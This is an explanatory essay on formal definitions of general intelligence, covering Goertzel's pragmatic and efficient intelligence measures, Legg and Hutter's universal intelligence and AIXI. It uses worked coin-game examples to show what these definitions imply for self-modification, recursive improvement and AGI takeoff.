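# Definitions of general intelligence and what they imply for self-modification and takeoff in AGI

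## Background: agents, environments, complexity and self-modification

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve many kinds of problem, including kinds the system was not prepared for. Humans have it in some measure, and most computer programs do not. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level general ability. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond that level in nearly every domain.

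Researchers have long disagreed about whether a generally intelligent machine must rewrite its own program, and whether it would improve explosively once it could. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher then building a system named Novamente, argued in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002) that any finite physical system will reach a ceiling on its intelligence unless it can modify its basic components. He compared learning a new way of thinking with having a brain chip that multiplies huge numbers in a tenth of a second. The chip, he argued, opens up a whole range of mental states that were previously out of reach.

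Others hold that neither consequence follows from general intelligence as such. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by how well an agent performs in a wide range of environments, whatever its internal design. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, leaves open whether progress after AGI would explode or taper off.

Part of the disagreement comes from how "intelligence" is defined. On a mailing list where Goertzel was discussing kinds of self-modification, Szegedy (2002) objected in *Re: Seed AI milestones* that almost every reasonably complex system is a universal machine, meaning that with enough time and memory it can compute whatever any other computer can. Rebuilding the lower layers of such a system can therefore make it more efficient but cannot extend what it can do in principle, and Szegedy doubted that anyone could prove much about the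 size of the efficiency gain. If that is right, a machine has little reason to rewrite itself under a definition of intelligence that ignores time and memory, but may have a strong reason under one that counts them. Predictions of an intelligence explosion also depend on the definition, because they presume that a single real number can measure a system's intelligence (Wang, Liu and Dougherty, 2018, *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*), and not every definition supplies such a number.

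### The agent, the environment and a coin game

Many of the formal definitions use a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is.

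Legg and Hutter illustrate the model with the Two Coins Game. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before they settle whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and the guesses are its actions. The environment is the system that tosses the coins and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

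A policy is a rule that maps an agent's history (everything it has observed, done and received so far) to its next action. "Always guess 1" is a policy that ignores the history. With fair coins it is the best policy and wins half the rounds, because two of the four equally likely outcomes contain exactly one head. "Always guess 0" wins a quarter of the rounds, and guessing at random wins a third.

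Now suppose that each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%, so "always guess 1" earns an average of 18 cents a round, while "always guess 2" earns 81. The better guess changes from 1 to 2 once the chance of heads passes two thirds. A player that does not know the bias does best by keeping a tally and changing its guess when the tally favors the other one. Most definitions of intelligence are meant to reward this sort of adaptation.

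The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward the policy is expected to collect there. In symbols, for a policy π and an environment μ,

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …),

where rₖ is the reward in round k and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. There is a snag: in a game that never ends, good and bad policies alike may collect an infinite total. Stopping the count at some fixed round only moves the problem. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 rounds they are about 900 and 936.

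The usual remedy is to discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds ahead. But an agent with this factor has no reason to plan much beyond 20 rounds, and someone has to choose the factor. Legg and Hutter prefer to allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game qualifies if the prize is half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. With fair coins, "always guess 1" then has a value of 1/2 and "always guess 0" a value of 1/4.

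In this model the environment defines the goal, so giving the agent a different task means changing what the environment rewards. The model doesn't specify how the agent produces its policy. Legg and Hutter allow the policy to come from a computer program, an incomputable function or a human pushing buttons, so a policy's value alone doesn't show whether the program behind it has ever modified itself. Whatever produces the policy is also outside the environment, so nothing that happens in the environment can damage it. An embedded agent, meaning one computed by its own environment, lacks this protection.

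### Complexity and the reference machine

Definitions of intelligence often mention complex goals, or simple and complex environments, so they need a measure of complexity. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a tiny program can print it with a loop. If a string instead records a trillion tosses of a fair coin as zeros and ones, the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly be about as long as the string, because it has to spell out the whole record. Most strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

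The formula is

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

K(x) is the length ℓ(p) of the shortest program p that makes the computer U output x. U is the reference machine, the universal computer on which program lengths are measured. Switching from U to another universal machine adds at most the length of a translator program that lets the new machine run U's programs, and this length is the same for every x. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible next to a trillion digits, but for short strings the choice of machine can change which of two strings is more complex. No program can compute K for every string, so in practice one has to approximate it.

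An environment also has a Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies how the environment responds, including the probabilities of any random responses. The Two Coins Game is simple in this sense because the program only has to specify the odds and the payment rule, even though a record of the game's tosses is an irregular string.

Intelligence tests reward a preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter give the example of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. People answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. People choose 10 because they apply Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence. Kolmogorov complexity defines "simplest" exactly, up to the choice of reference machine.

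### Learning, self-modification, recursive improvement and takeoff

Arguments about AGI often slide from one of these to the next, although each can occur without the one that follows it.

The coin player that keeps a tally is learning. Its guesses improve as the stored number changes, but its program stays the same. Self-modification occurs when a system changes its own program, rather than the data the program stores. The player would modify itself if it replaced its tallying routine with one that also looked for patterns from toss to toss.

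The line between program and data depends on the level at which one looks at a system. Goertzel describes a computer system as a stack, with hardware at the bottom, then the operating system, the programming language and the AI program, and the program's easily changed parts on top. A change near the top resembles learning, while a change to the source code reaches deeper. In the 2002 mailing-list exchange, Goertzel contrasted the human brain, whose low-level learning mechanisms stay fixed while its skills and concepts change, with an imaginary brain that could replace its own neurons. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, answered that the human case is simply learning, a "weakly" self-improving process. He divided the stronger processes further, separating deliberate changes to a mind's content from deliberate changes to its source code. The ambiguity persists in work on language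 models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) criticizes researchers for applying "self-improving" both to a model that corrects an error in its own draft and to an agent that rewrites its own codebase.

Self-modification does not have to improve anything. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His example is the polymorphic virus, which alters its own code as it spreads but does not become more capable.

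Recursive improvement is a loop in which AI helps to produce better AI, whether or not any system rewrites itself. The idea dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an "ultraintelligent machine" could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that Good described a feedback process in technology, which can run through a research organization of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. Genewein and colleagues likewise give the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" a purely structural meaning. One of their examples is AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, which reached superhuman play by training on games against itself. Each improvement in play supplied better training material for the next. AlphaZero's design stayed fixed throughout, and the example also shows that such a loop can level off.

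Some authors use the term more strictly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) classes a robot that gets better at grasping through a fixed learning procedure as only learning, and calls the improvement recursive when the robot also revises that procedure. AlphaZero would not count under this definition, so it helps to check which sense an author uses before comparing claims about how close recursive self-improvement is.

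Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and is rapid if it takes months or less. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by recursive improvement at an increasing pace. Recursive improvement can also slow down, because each gain may make the next one easier or harder to find. Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the possibility of an explosion, argued in 2002 that human culture is a poor guide to how a self-improving mind would grow, because culture has grown roughly exponentially while the human brain behind it has stayed much the same. Yudkowsky concluded that one cannot safely assume such a mind would grow at least exponentially in its early stages, or at most exponentially in its later ones. A takeoff could also happen without recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues suggest that millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each running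 orders of magnitude faster than before, might together amount to superintelligence even if no single copy was above human level.

### What the definitions score

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gathered some 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Chen examined six families of definition, from IQ scores to the ability to predict, and reported that none is widely accepted.

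Sorting definitions of intelligence by what they measure helps with questions about how an AGI must be built. Many measure performance alone, such as Goertzel's "ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment" and Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which averages an agent's value over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Others measure performance relative to the available resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil speaks of making optimal use of limited resources, including time, and Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Definitions that measure learning speed can rank a quick child above a knowledgeable adult, and the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" suggests this kind of definition. Still others measure likeness to humans.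 In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine passes if judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's, and the working definition of AGI that Genewein and colleagues adopt requires the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

A few entries in the collection mix these standards, including one that bears directly on self-modification. The AI developer Peter Voss defines intelligence as the ability to learn anything, and adds that an AGI must be able to "improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning". Under this definition, the ability to improve itself is part of what "AGI" means, so no argument is needed to show that an AGI will have it. The definition leaves open whether an AGI must also rewrite its program, since the coin player with its tally improves by self-directed learning without changing its code.

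## Intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments

Goertzel's informal definition of intelligence changed little between 2002 and 2021. In January 2002 someone on a mailing list proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to recognize novelty and learn from it. Goertzel (2002), in *intelligence*, preferred "The ability to achieve a variety of complex goals", and offered a second version that ended with "in complex environments". He wrote that the definition becomes rigorous once one adds a way to measure complexity mathematically. He conceded that the result would be hard to connect to an IQ test, because mathematical measures of complexity rely on "slippery things like Universal Turing Machines".

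In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) start from a robotics treatise by Winkless and Browning, who described intelligence as the ability "to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions". This excludes chess programs, which deal only with a few kinds of piece in a limited range of arrangements. But what counts as unpredictable depends on the observer. A creature used to living inside stars, or in ten dimensions, might find our surroundings as predictable as we find a chessboard. In their earlier work, they had used a variant, "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". Appropriate behavior then means achieving an organism's goals, such as food, survival and status, and unpredictable conditions are one of the things that make those goals complex. Goertzel and Pennachin admit that the variant is still subjective, since somebody has to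 decide which goals and environments are complex.

For the meaning of "complex", Goertzel relies on a theory of pattern that he had been developing in books since the early 1990s. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, reviews that work and equates complexity with having a rich variety of patterns. In the early version of the theory, a pair (f, x) is a pattern in an object y if applying f to x produces y, and if

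σ(f) + σ(x) < σ(y),

where σ measures how much it takes to describe something, for instance its length in some language. Suppose that y is a text of 1,000 characters, and that a routine of 150 characters can rebuild it from an input of 50. The routine and its input take up only 200 characters together, so they form a pattern in the text. In a later version, Goertzel also grades patterns by the share of the description they save, which is 80% here if running the routine costs nothing.

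Goertzel calls an environment complex when it has many different regularities for an agent to find. This differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which is high for a long record of coin tosses even though the record has hardly any pattern. Noise alone does not make an environment complex in Goertzel's sense. A long string of zeros is not complex either, because it has a very strong pattern but little variety.

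### What the word "complex" adds

The definition needs the word "complex" because without it a thermostat, which has one goal and nearly always achieves it, would count as highly intelligent. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defines intelligence as "an entity's ability to achieve goals" and adds that greater intelligence copes with more complex and novel situations. Thermostats and mollusks are at the bottom of the resulting scale, and autonomous flight control systems and humans are near the top.

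A machine could handle a very complex situation with a response its designers had prepared for exactly that situation. It would satisfy Goertzel's wording, which doesn't require the situation to be new. Voss's standard does, so by that standard the machine would look much less intelligent as soon as the situation changed.

Variety matters too, but the 2007 wording does not require it. An autopilot that can land one type of aircraft in any weather achieves a complex goal in a complex environment, but it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter grouped Goertzel's wording with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems", because both seem to call for success in a complex environment rather than across a wide range of environments. They did not consider the difference fundamental. Goertzel had claimed that a system he was developing could, with enough resources, do arbitrarily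 well on the ranking of agents from which they derived their measure, so he presumably saw no serious conflict.

Voss points out that if Deep Blue's designers had also made it learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases, it would not have become chess champion, other things being equal. A general system may well do worse on any single task than a specialist with the same resources.

### Complex environments can be easy

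Doing well in a more complex environment does not always take more intelligence. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment where the relationships between actions and observations are so rich that any program describing it would have to be very long, but the agent always receives the full reward, whatever it does. An agent is unlikely to predict what it will observe next, but every policy is optimal, including doing nothing.

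The same is true of a variant of the Two Coins Game in which an elaborate simulation of the world's weather determines how the coins fall, but the player wins a dollar for every guess, right or wrong. A player who always guesses "1" earns as much as one who forecasts the simulated weather.

Goertzel's wording calls for a complex goal as well as a complex environment. This excludes a goal that any behavior satisfies, which is about as simple as a goal can be, but it doesn't exclude complex goals that are easy to achieve. Suppose guessing 1 always earns a dollar, while any other guess earns between 0 and 99 cents, depending in some intricate way on the simulated weather and all the earlier guesses. This goal and the environment each take a long program to describe, but no agent can earn more than the brick.

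Legg and Hutter conclude that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. Both versions of the weather game are easy by this standard, since "always guess 1" solves them.

The standard also needs to account for running time, as chess shows. A fairly short program can play chess perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, although nobody could wait for it to finish. Chess is therefore an easy problem if only the length of the solution counts. Legg and Hutter make a similar point when they discuss practical tests. They remark that people would not usually call a very short algorithm simple if it takes an enormous amount of time to run, and they mention measures of complexity that combine length with running time. So the definition probably captures what its users mean only if "complex goals" are goals whose simplest good solutions are complex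 when running time is counted as well as length.

### The formal measures

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) gave the informal definition a mathematical form and introduced pragmatic general intelligence, efficient pragmatic general intelligence and a "degree of generality". The formulas below follow Goertzel's 2021 restatement.

Goertzel changes the agent model by separating the goal from the environment. The agent receives goals as an additional input, and a goal is a function that assigns a reward to a stretch of the agent's history. The same pair of coins can then be used with several goals. One goal might reward correct guesses and another might reward wrong ones, and a tally of past tosses would help with both.

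The value of a policy now depends on the goal and on a period of time:

V(π, μ, g, T) = E(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

Here π is the agent's policy, μ the environment, g the goal, and T a period of n steps during which the agent has that goal. The rewards r₁ to rₙ are the ones that g assigns during the period, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The pragmatic general intelligence of the agent is

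Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, n) · V(π, μ, g, T),

where the sum runs over all environments, goals and periods, and the new symbols have these meanings:

- ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, given by a probability distribution over environments.
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g for an agent in environment μ.
- τ(g, μ, n) is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over n steps, and 0 if it does not. Nobody can judge a plan to win at chess after two moves.

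Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence sets its weights by program length, while Goertzel allows any distributions. The factor τ includes or excludes periods but doesn't shrink the contribution of those it includes. Because there may be infinitely many of these, the sum can grow without limit, so Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where it converges.

Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also takes account of cost:

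Πₑ(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, n) · (η(Q) / Q) · V(π, μ, g, T).

Q is the amount of computational resources the agent uses, and η(Q) is the probability that it uses that amount when pursuing goal g in environment μ over period T. The sum now also runs over the possible values of Q.

Suppose there is a single environment, goal and period, each with a weight of 1. Agent A achieves 0.9 and always uses 100 units of computation, while agent B achieves 0.6 and always uses 10. A leads by 0.9 to 0.6 on the first measure. On the second, A scores 0.9/100 = 0.009 and B scores 0.6/10 = 0.06, almost seven times as high.

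Goertzel and Pennachin had already drawn this distinction in words. They imagined one program that runs on 5,000 machines and scores 500 on a computer IQ test, and another that runs on one machine and scores 100. The first has more intelligence but less "efficient intelligence".

Dividing by resource use has odd effects. An agent that achieves only 0.1 but uses a single unit scores 0.1, which beats both A and B. Something close to a thermostat could therefore score highest, unless ν and γ give most of the weight to problems on which agents that use few resources achieve almost nothing. Irregular resource use also raises an agent's score. If A used 10 units half the time and 190 units the other half, its average use would still be 100, but its score would rise from 0.009 to about 0.047, because the formula averages 1/Q and the 10-unit runs contribute most of that average.

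Q also combines processing time, memory and energy in one number, so somebody has to decide how much memory is equivalent to a second of processing. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids this decision by treating time, memory and energy as separate quantities to minimize while maximizing the agent's success at its goals. Under that approach, neither A nor B ranks above the other, because A achieves more and B uses fewer resources.

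Neither measure shows whether an agent is general, since a high total can come from great success in a few heavily weighted environments. In 2010 Goertzel proposed the degree of generality as a rigorous way to distinguish general AI from narrow AI, and his 2021 review defines such a measure under the name "intellectual breadth". Call each combination of environment, goal and period a context. The first step is to work out how efficiently the agent succeeds in each context:

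χ(μ, g, T) = Σ η(Q) · V(π, μ, g, T) / Q,

where the sum runs over the possible values of Q. The next step is to multiply each χ by the weights ν, γ and τ of its context, and to divide by the total over all contexts. This gives each context a share P of the agent's overall success, and the shares add up to 1. The agent's breadth is the entropy of the shares,

H = −Σ P · log P,

which is zero if all the success comes from one context and highest if every context contributes equally.

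Suppose there are four contexts with equal weights. An agent that succeeds equally in all of them has four shares of 0.25 and a breadth of 2 bits (taking logarithms to base 2). A specialist that gets 97% of its success from one context and 1% from each of the others has a breadth of about 0.24 bits. But an agent that does equally badly in all four contexts also has a breadth of 2 bits, because dividing by the total removes information about how well it did. Goertzel accepts this, describing breadth as largely independent of how capable the system is. A general AI therefore needs both high breadth and high capability. Since breadth varies continuously, anyone sorting systems into general and narrow still has to choose a cut-off.

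### Who chooses the distributions?

The main objection to these measures is that the result depends on the choice of ν and γ. Suppose that agent C achieves 0.9 at chess and 0.2 in conversation, while agent D achieves 0.3 at chess and 0.7 in conversation. If chess and conversation have equal weight, C leads by 0.55 to 0.50. If chess has a weight of 0.2 and conversation 0.8, D leads by 0.62 to 0.34. The agents tie when chess has a weight of about 0.45, and we can't determine from the agents themselves whether the right weight is above or below that. Breadth has the same problem, because each context's share depends on the weights.

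Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, concede that such approaches always depend on who defines the complexity measure. They say the choice of measure stops mattering for very large objects, but intelligence in the real world deals with medium-sized ones. They add that one could argue that much of intelligence consists in finding the right language for modeling reality and the right way to measure complexity. If so, a measure of intelligence that takes both as given leaves out much of what it is supposed to measure.

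Goertzel and Pennachin defend this approach by arguing that real intelligence is always partly specialized. Physics limits how much information a system can process with a given amount of space, time and energy, and any system with finite resources will be better at some things than at others. Humans, for example, are much smarter in three dimensions than we would be in seventeen. Goertzel and Pennachin add that most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract, but are much more accurate when the same task concerns a familiar social situation. They call a totally general intelligence a fiction, though perhaps a useful mathematical one.

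The defense is a reason for a practical measure to favor some environments over others, but it doesn't determine which ones. People who accept the whole defense can still disagree about whether C or D is more intelligent.

Goertzel (2009) proposed a way to set the weights in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, an "Embodied Communication Prior" that counts something as simple if it is easy to communicate within a community of embodied agents. He meant this to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism, but it seems to avoid the first much better than the second. Goertzel and Monroe defend the proposal by arguing that human intelligence evolved largely from the need to interact with other people in a shared physical setting, so the prior favors the conditions that shaped humans. It may be a sensible choice for someone who wants a humanlike AGI,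 but there is no special reason to apply it to a system that designs proteins or trades with other programs.

### From the definition to a design

Goertzel and Pennachin held that intelligence is "about what, not how", so a definition should not mention a system's internal workings. They left open the possibility that "what" implies "how", since any sufficiently intelligent system might need certain structures, but they thought neither psychology nor AI was anywhere near able to test this.

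The definition alone implies very little about a system's structure. By this definition, Goertzel and Pennachin rank AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with infinite computing power, among the most intelligent programs in their volume. Goertzel and Monroe note that a very short program is enough for a nearly optimal agent, given nearly infinite computing resources. If intelligence means maximizing some function of behavior, then building an AGI is, according to Goertzel and Pennachin, basically a problem of using space and time efficiently.

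Goertzel therefore reaches his design conclusions by assuming, in addition to the definition, that resources are limited and that the agent will live in a particular kind of environment. An agent with limited resources cannot do well everywhere, so it should do well in the environments it will meet. An agent whose internal structure fits the regularities of those environments can avoid much searching. Goertzel and Monroe conclude that any real general intelligence will combine general principles with structures that reflect its tasks and surroundings. One such principle is Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions from the simplest model that accurately fits past observations.

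Goertzel calls the more specific half of this conclusion the Mind-World Correspondence Principle. Under this principle, a complex system with limited resources can be generally intelligent in a complex environment only if its internal dynamics show many of the same high-level patterns as the environment. He and Monroe give the example of hierarchy, which is prominent in the human brain and which they think is useful because our part of the physical world contains so many hierarchies.

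The Embodied Communication Prior leads Goertzel to give a humanlike AGI separate kinds of memory for facts, skills, sensations, episodes, attention and goals. Each kind has its own process for creating knowledge, which tends to get stuck when the possibilities multiply beyond what it can search. A process looking for a sequence of movements, for example, may face millions of candidates until a few facts about the objects involved rule out nearly all of them. Goertzel calls this mutual help between processes "cognitive synergy". In 2009 he suggested that every advanced general intelligence with feasible resources might have to obey this principle, and he based a design named OpenCogPrime on it.

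The proposal is hard to test, partly because, as Goertzel and Monroe point out, ten processes may work together very well even though no five of them do. A partial system that performs poorly is therefore weak evidence against the full design, and only partial systems were available. In 2009 people were using OpenCogPrime to control pets in virtual worlds and to draw conclusions from relationships extracted from text. In 2021 Goertzel was working on a successor, OpenCog Hyperon, and acknowledged that nobody had yet built a human-level AGI.

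Even if an intelligent system's internal dynamics must mirror its environment, it doesn't follow that its designers have to build in the matching structures, because a general learning method might acquire them from experience. Goertzel's case for building in separate memory systems needs the further premise that learning them from scratch would be impractical, which depends in part on how much data and computation are available. Whether the structures are built in or learned, the system need not rewrite its own program. In 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin guessed that any AGI with resources like ours would share our mixture of specializations, and they called the practical possibility of a purely general system an open question.

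### Beyond a single score

By 2021 Goertzel no longer equated intelligence with achieving complex goals in complex environments, which he called a partial conception of it. He wrote that intelligence in general is open-ended and that no single number or list of numbers measures it. He treated success at goals as one of several measurable aspects of intelligence. He named three others, joy, growth and choice, and defined them in terms of pattern. Joy is the persistence of patterns over time, and growth is the creation of new ones.

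This change affects the formulas because the distribution γ specifies in advance which goals count and how much. Goertzel and Monroe describe a rival view of intelligence, due to Weinbaum and Veitas, that centers on self-modification that leads a system to understand the world in new ways and find new goals. An agent could be very good at this and get no credit for it under Π, since γ might give its new goals a weight of zero. Extending γ to include those goals would require knowing beforehand what the agent would discover.

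Goertzel's advice to designers changed accordingly. In 2021 he argued against understanding or building a real general intelligence as a simple maximizer of one utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. He thought an early AGI should instead pursue several objectives at once, including versions of joy, growth and choice, as well as survival and human safety. Such a system will have some freedom to interpret its objectives, and Goertzel expects an advanced one to need the flexibility to revise its own code and goals. He therefore thinks a formal statement of an AGI's objectives means little apart from the practical situations in which the system develops.

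## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

Goertzel's formulas require someone to choose which environments and goals count. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would not depend on anyone's view of which tasks are important. They condensed ten psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and translated it part by part into a formula.

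### From the phrase to the formula

An agent needs a way to learn its goal. If designers built the goal in, each agent would have only one, and explaining the goal in words would require an agent that understands language. Legg and Hutter therefore convey the goal through reward, much as animal trainers use food. One drawback is that an agent may do badly even on an easy task because it never worked out what the task was.

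The agent's "ability to achieve goals" in an environment μ is then its value V(π, μ), the total reward it can expect there. The measure includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1, and no environment counts for more simply because its rewards are larger numbers. Some critics found the limit unrealistic, since nothing in the physical universe caps anyone's reward. Legg and Hutter replied that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. In a more accurate model, a separate goal system would make that interpretation and could easily keep total reward within the limit. They treated this system as part of the environment for simplicity. They could not have put it under the agent's control, because a perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward.

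Legg and Hutter include only environments in which a program can compute the probabilities of what happens after each action. These environments can still involve chance, as in the Two Coins Game. Without this restriction, the range would include every possible rule for those probabilities. There are uncountably many such rules, and most have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests. Most would also have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter argue that the restriction is minor, since no known law of physics, including the laws of quantum theory, is incomputable in this sense. If someone discovered an exception, it might be possible to define a similar measure using a stronger model of computation.

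The remaining problem is how to combine infinitely many values into one number. Equal weights won't work, because they would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. Each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, because a bit has two possible values, so an environment with complexity K(μ) has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)). The programs follow a format in which no program is the beginning of a longer one, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is

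Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where Υ is the Greek capital upsilon and the sum runs over all the eligible environments. The weights depend on the reference machine, since K does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because the environments include one that always pays the maximum and one that never pays anything.

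### Why simple environments count most

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" You get the note only if you answer yes. After a dozen rounds you have worked this out and keep answering yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots you for it. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have answered no and lived. Legg and Hutter hold that yes was still the more intelligent answer, given what you knew.

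A measure of intelligence should therefore reward agents, on average, for preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits their experience. The weights are meant to do this by giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. A program for the game in which yes always wins a note can be shorter than one for a game in which yes is fatal in round 13, so the ordinary game gets more weight.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. The appeal does need a defense, because any weights with a finite total would keep the sum of infinitely many values finite, including weights that favored environments of middling complexity. Legg and Hutter mostly rely on the razor being widely regarded as the rational way to choose between hypotheses, and on IQ tests whose correct answers depend on using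 it.

According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well when their performance is averaged uniformly over every possible problem. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are not uniform. They are right, but this also means that a learner's high score depends on the assumption that regular environments matter more than irregular ones.

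### An example with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. A specialist performs perfectly in the most complex one and poorly in the others, while a generalist performs fairly well in all three.

| Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
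| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.6 |

The specialist's score is 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.03125, or about 0.069. The generalist's is 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.01875, or about 0.244. A perfect performance in the 5-bit environment adds only about 0.03, which is less than the generalist gains from the 3-bit environment.

If the specialist were instead perfect in the 2-bit environment and scored 0.1 in the other two, it would total about 0.266 and beat the generalist. So Υ does not reward breadth as such, unlike the separate measure of breadth that Goertzel proposed. Specialists usually do badly because their specialties are complex and they neglect many simpler environments.

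### A ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter checked whether their formula ranks agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom, and in general only an agent that was trying to fail would do worse. The random agent collects some reward because some environments reward any action, but it cannot exploit even the simplest regularity.

Deep Blue is highly skilled in one complex environment, chess. If the shortest program that simulates chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to Deep Blue's score. Since Deep Blue can do nothing else, its universal intelligence is very low.

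The next agent learns by keeping a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the highest average reward for its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose badly to Deep Blue at chess, but it ranks higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit basic regularities in a huge number of environments.

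This learner misses patterns that span more than one round. Suppose a game has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The learner cannot connect its current action to its previous one, so it will tend to repeat whichever action has the better record. It will probably get less reward than the random agent, which switches half the time. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can discover that it should alternate.

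A longer memory doesn't help an agent that looks only at its next reward. In another of Legg and Hutter's games, the agent is at the bottom of a slide. Resting in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests collects 1/16, while one that keeps climbing and sliding collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. Both table learners rest, except when a random action makes them climb. An agent that maximizes the sum of its next two rewards will climb.

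The ranking is based on informal arguments that each improvement helps in most environments, though not necessarily in all of them, as the random agent's likely success in the alternating game shows. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They also don't know where humans belong in the ranking. They suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory information.

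### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that ranks highest on the measure. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it from two existing theories. It predicts with Solomonoff induction and chooses actions with sequential decision theory, which finds the best actions when the probabilities are known.

AIXI starts with a weighted mixture of hypotheses about which environment the agent is in. Each computable environment μ is one hypothesis, with initial weight 2^(−K(μ)). As the agent gains experience, hypotheses that predicted it well gain weight relative to the others, and those that contradict it fall to zero weight.

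AIXI then uses the mixture to plan. It considers every possible sequence of actions and outcomes up to the end of its life. It assumes that it will choose the best action at each step, and it averages over the possible outcomes of each action using the current weights. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compares this to the way chess programs search through moves and replies, although here the replies come from an unknown environment rather than an opponent.

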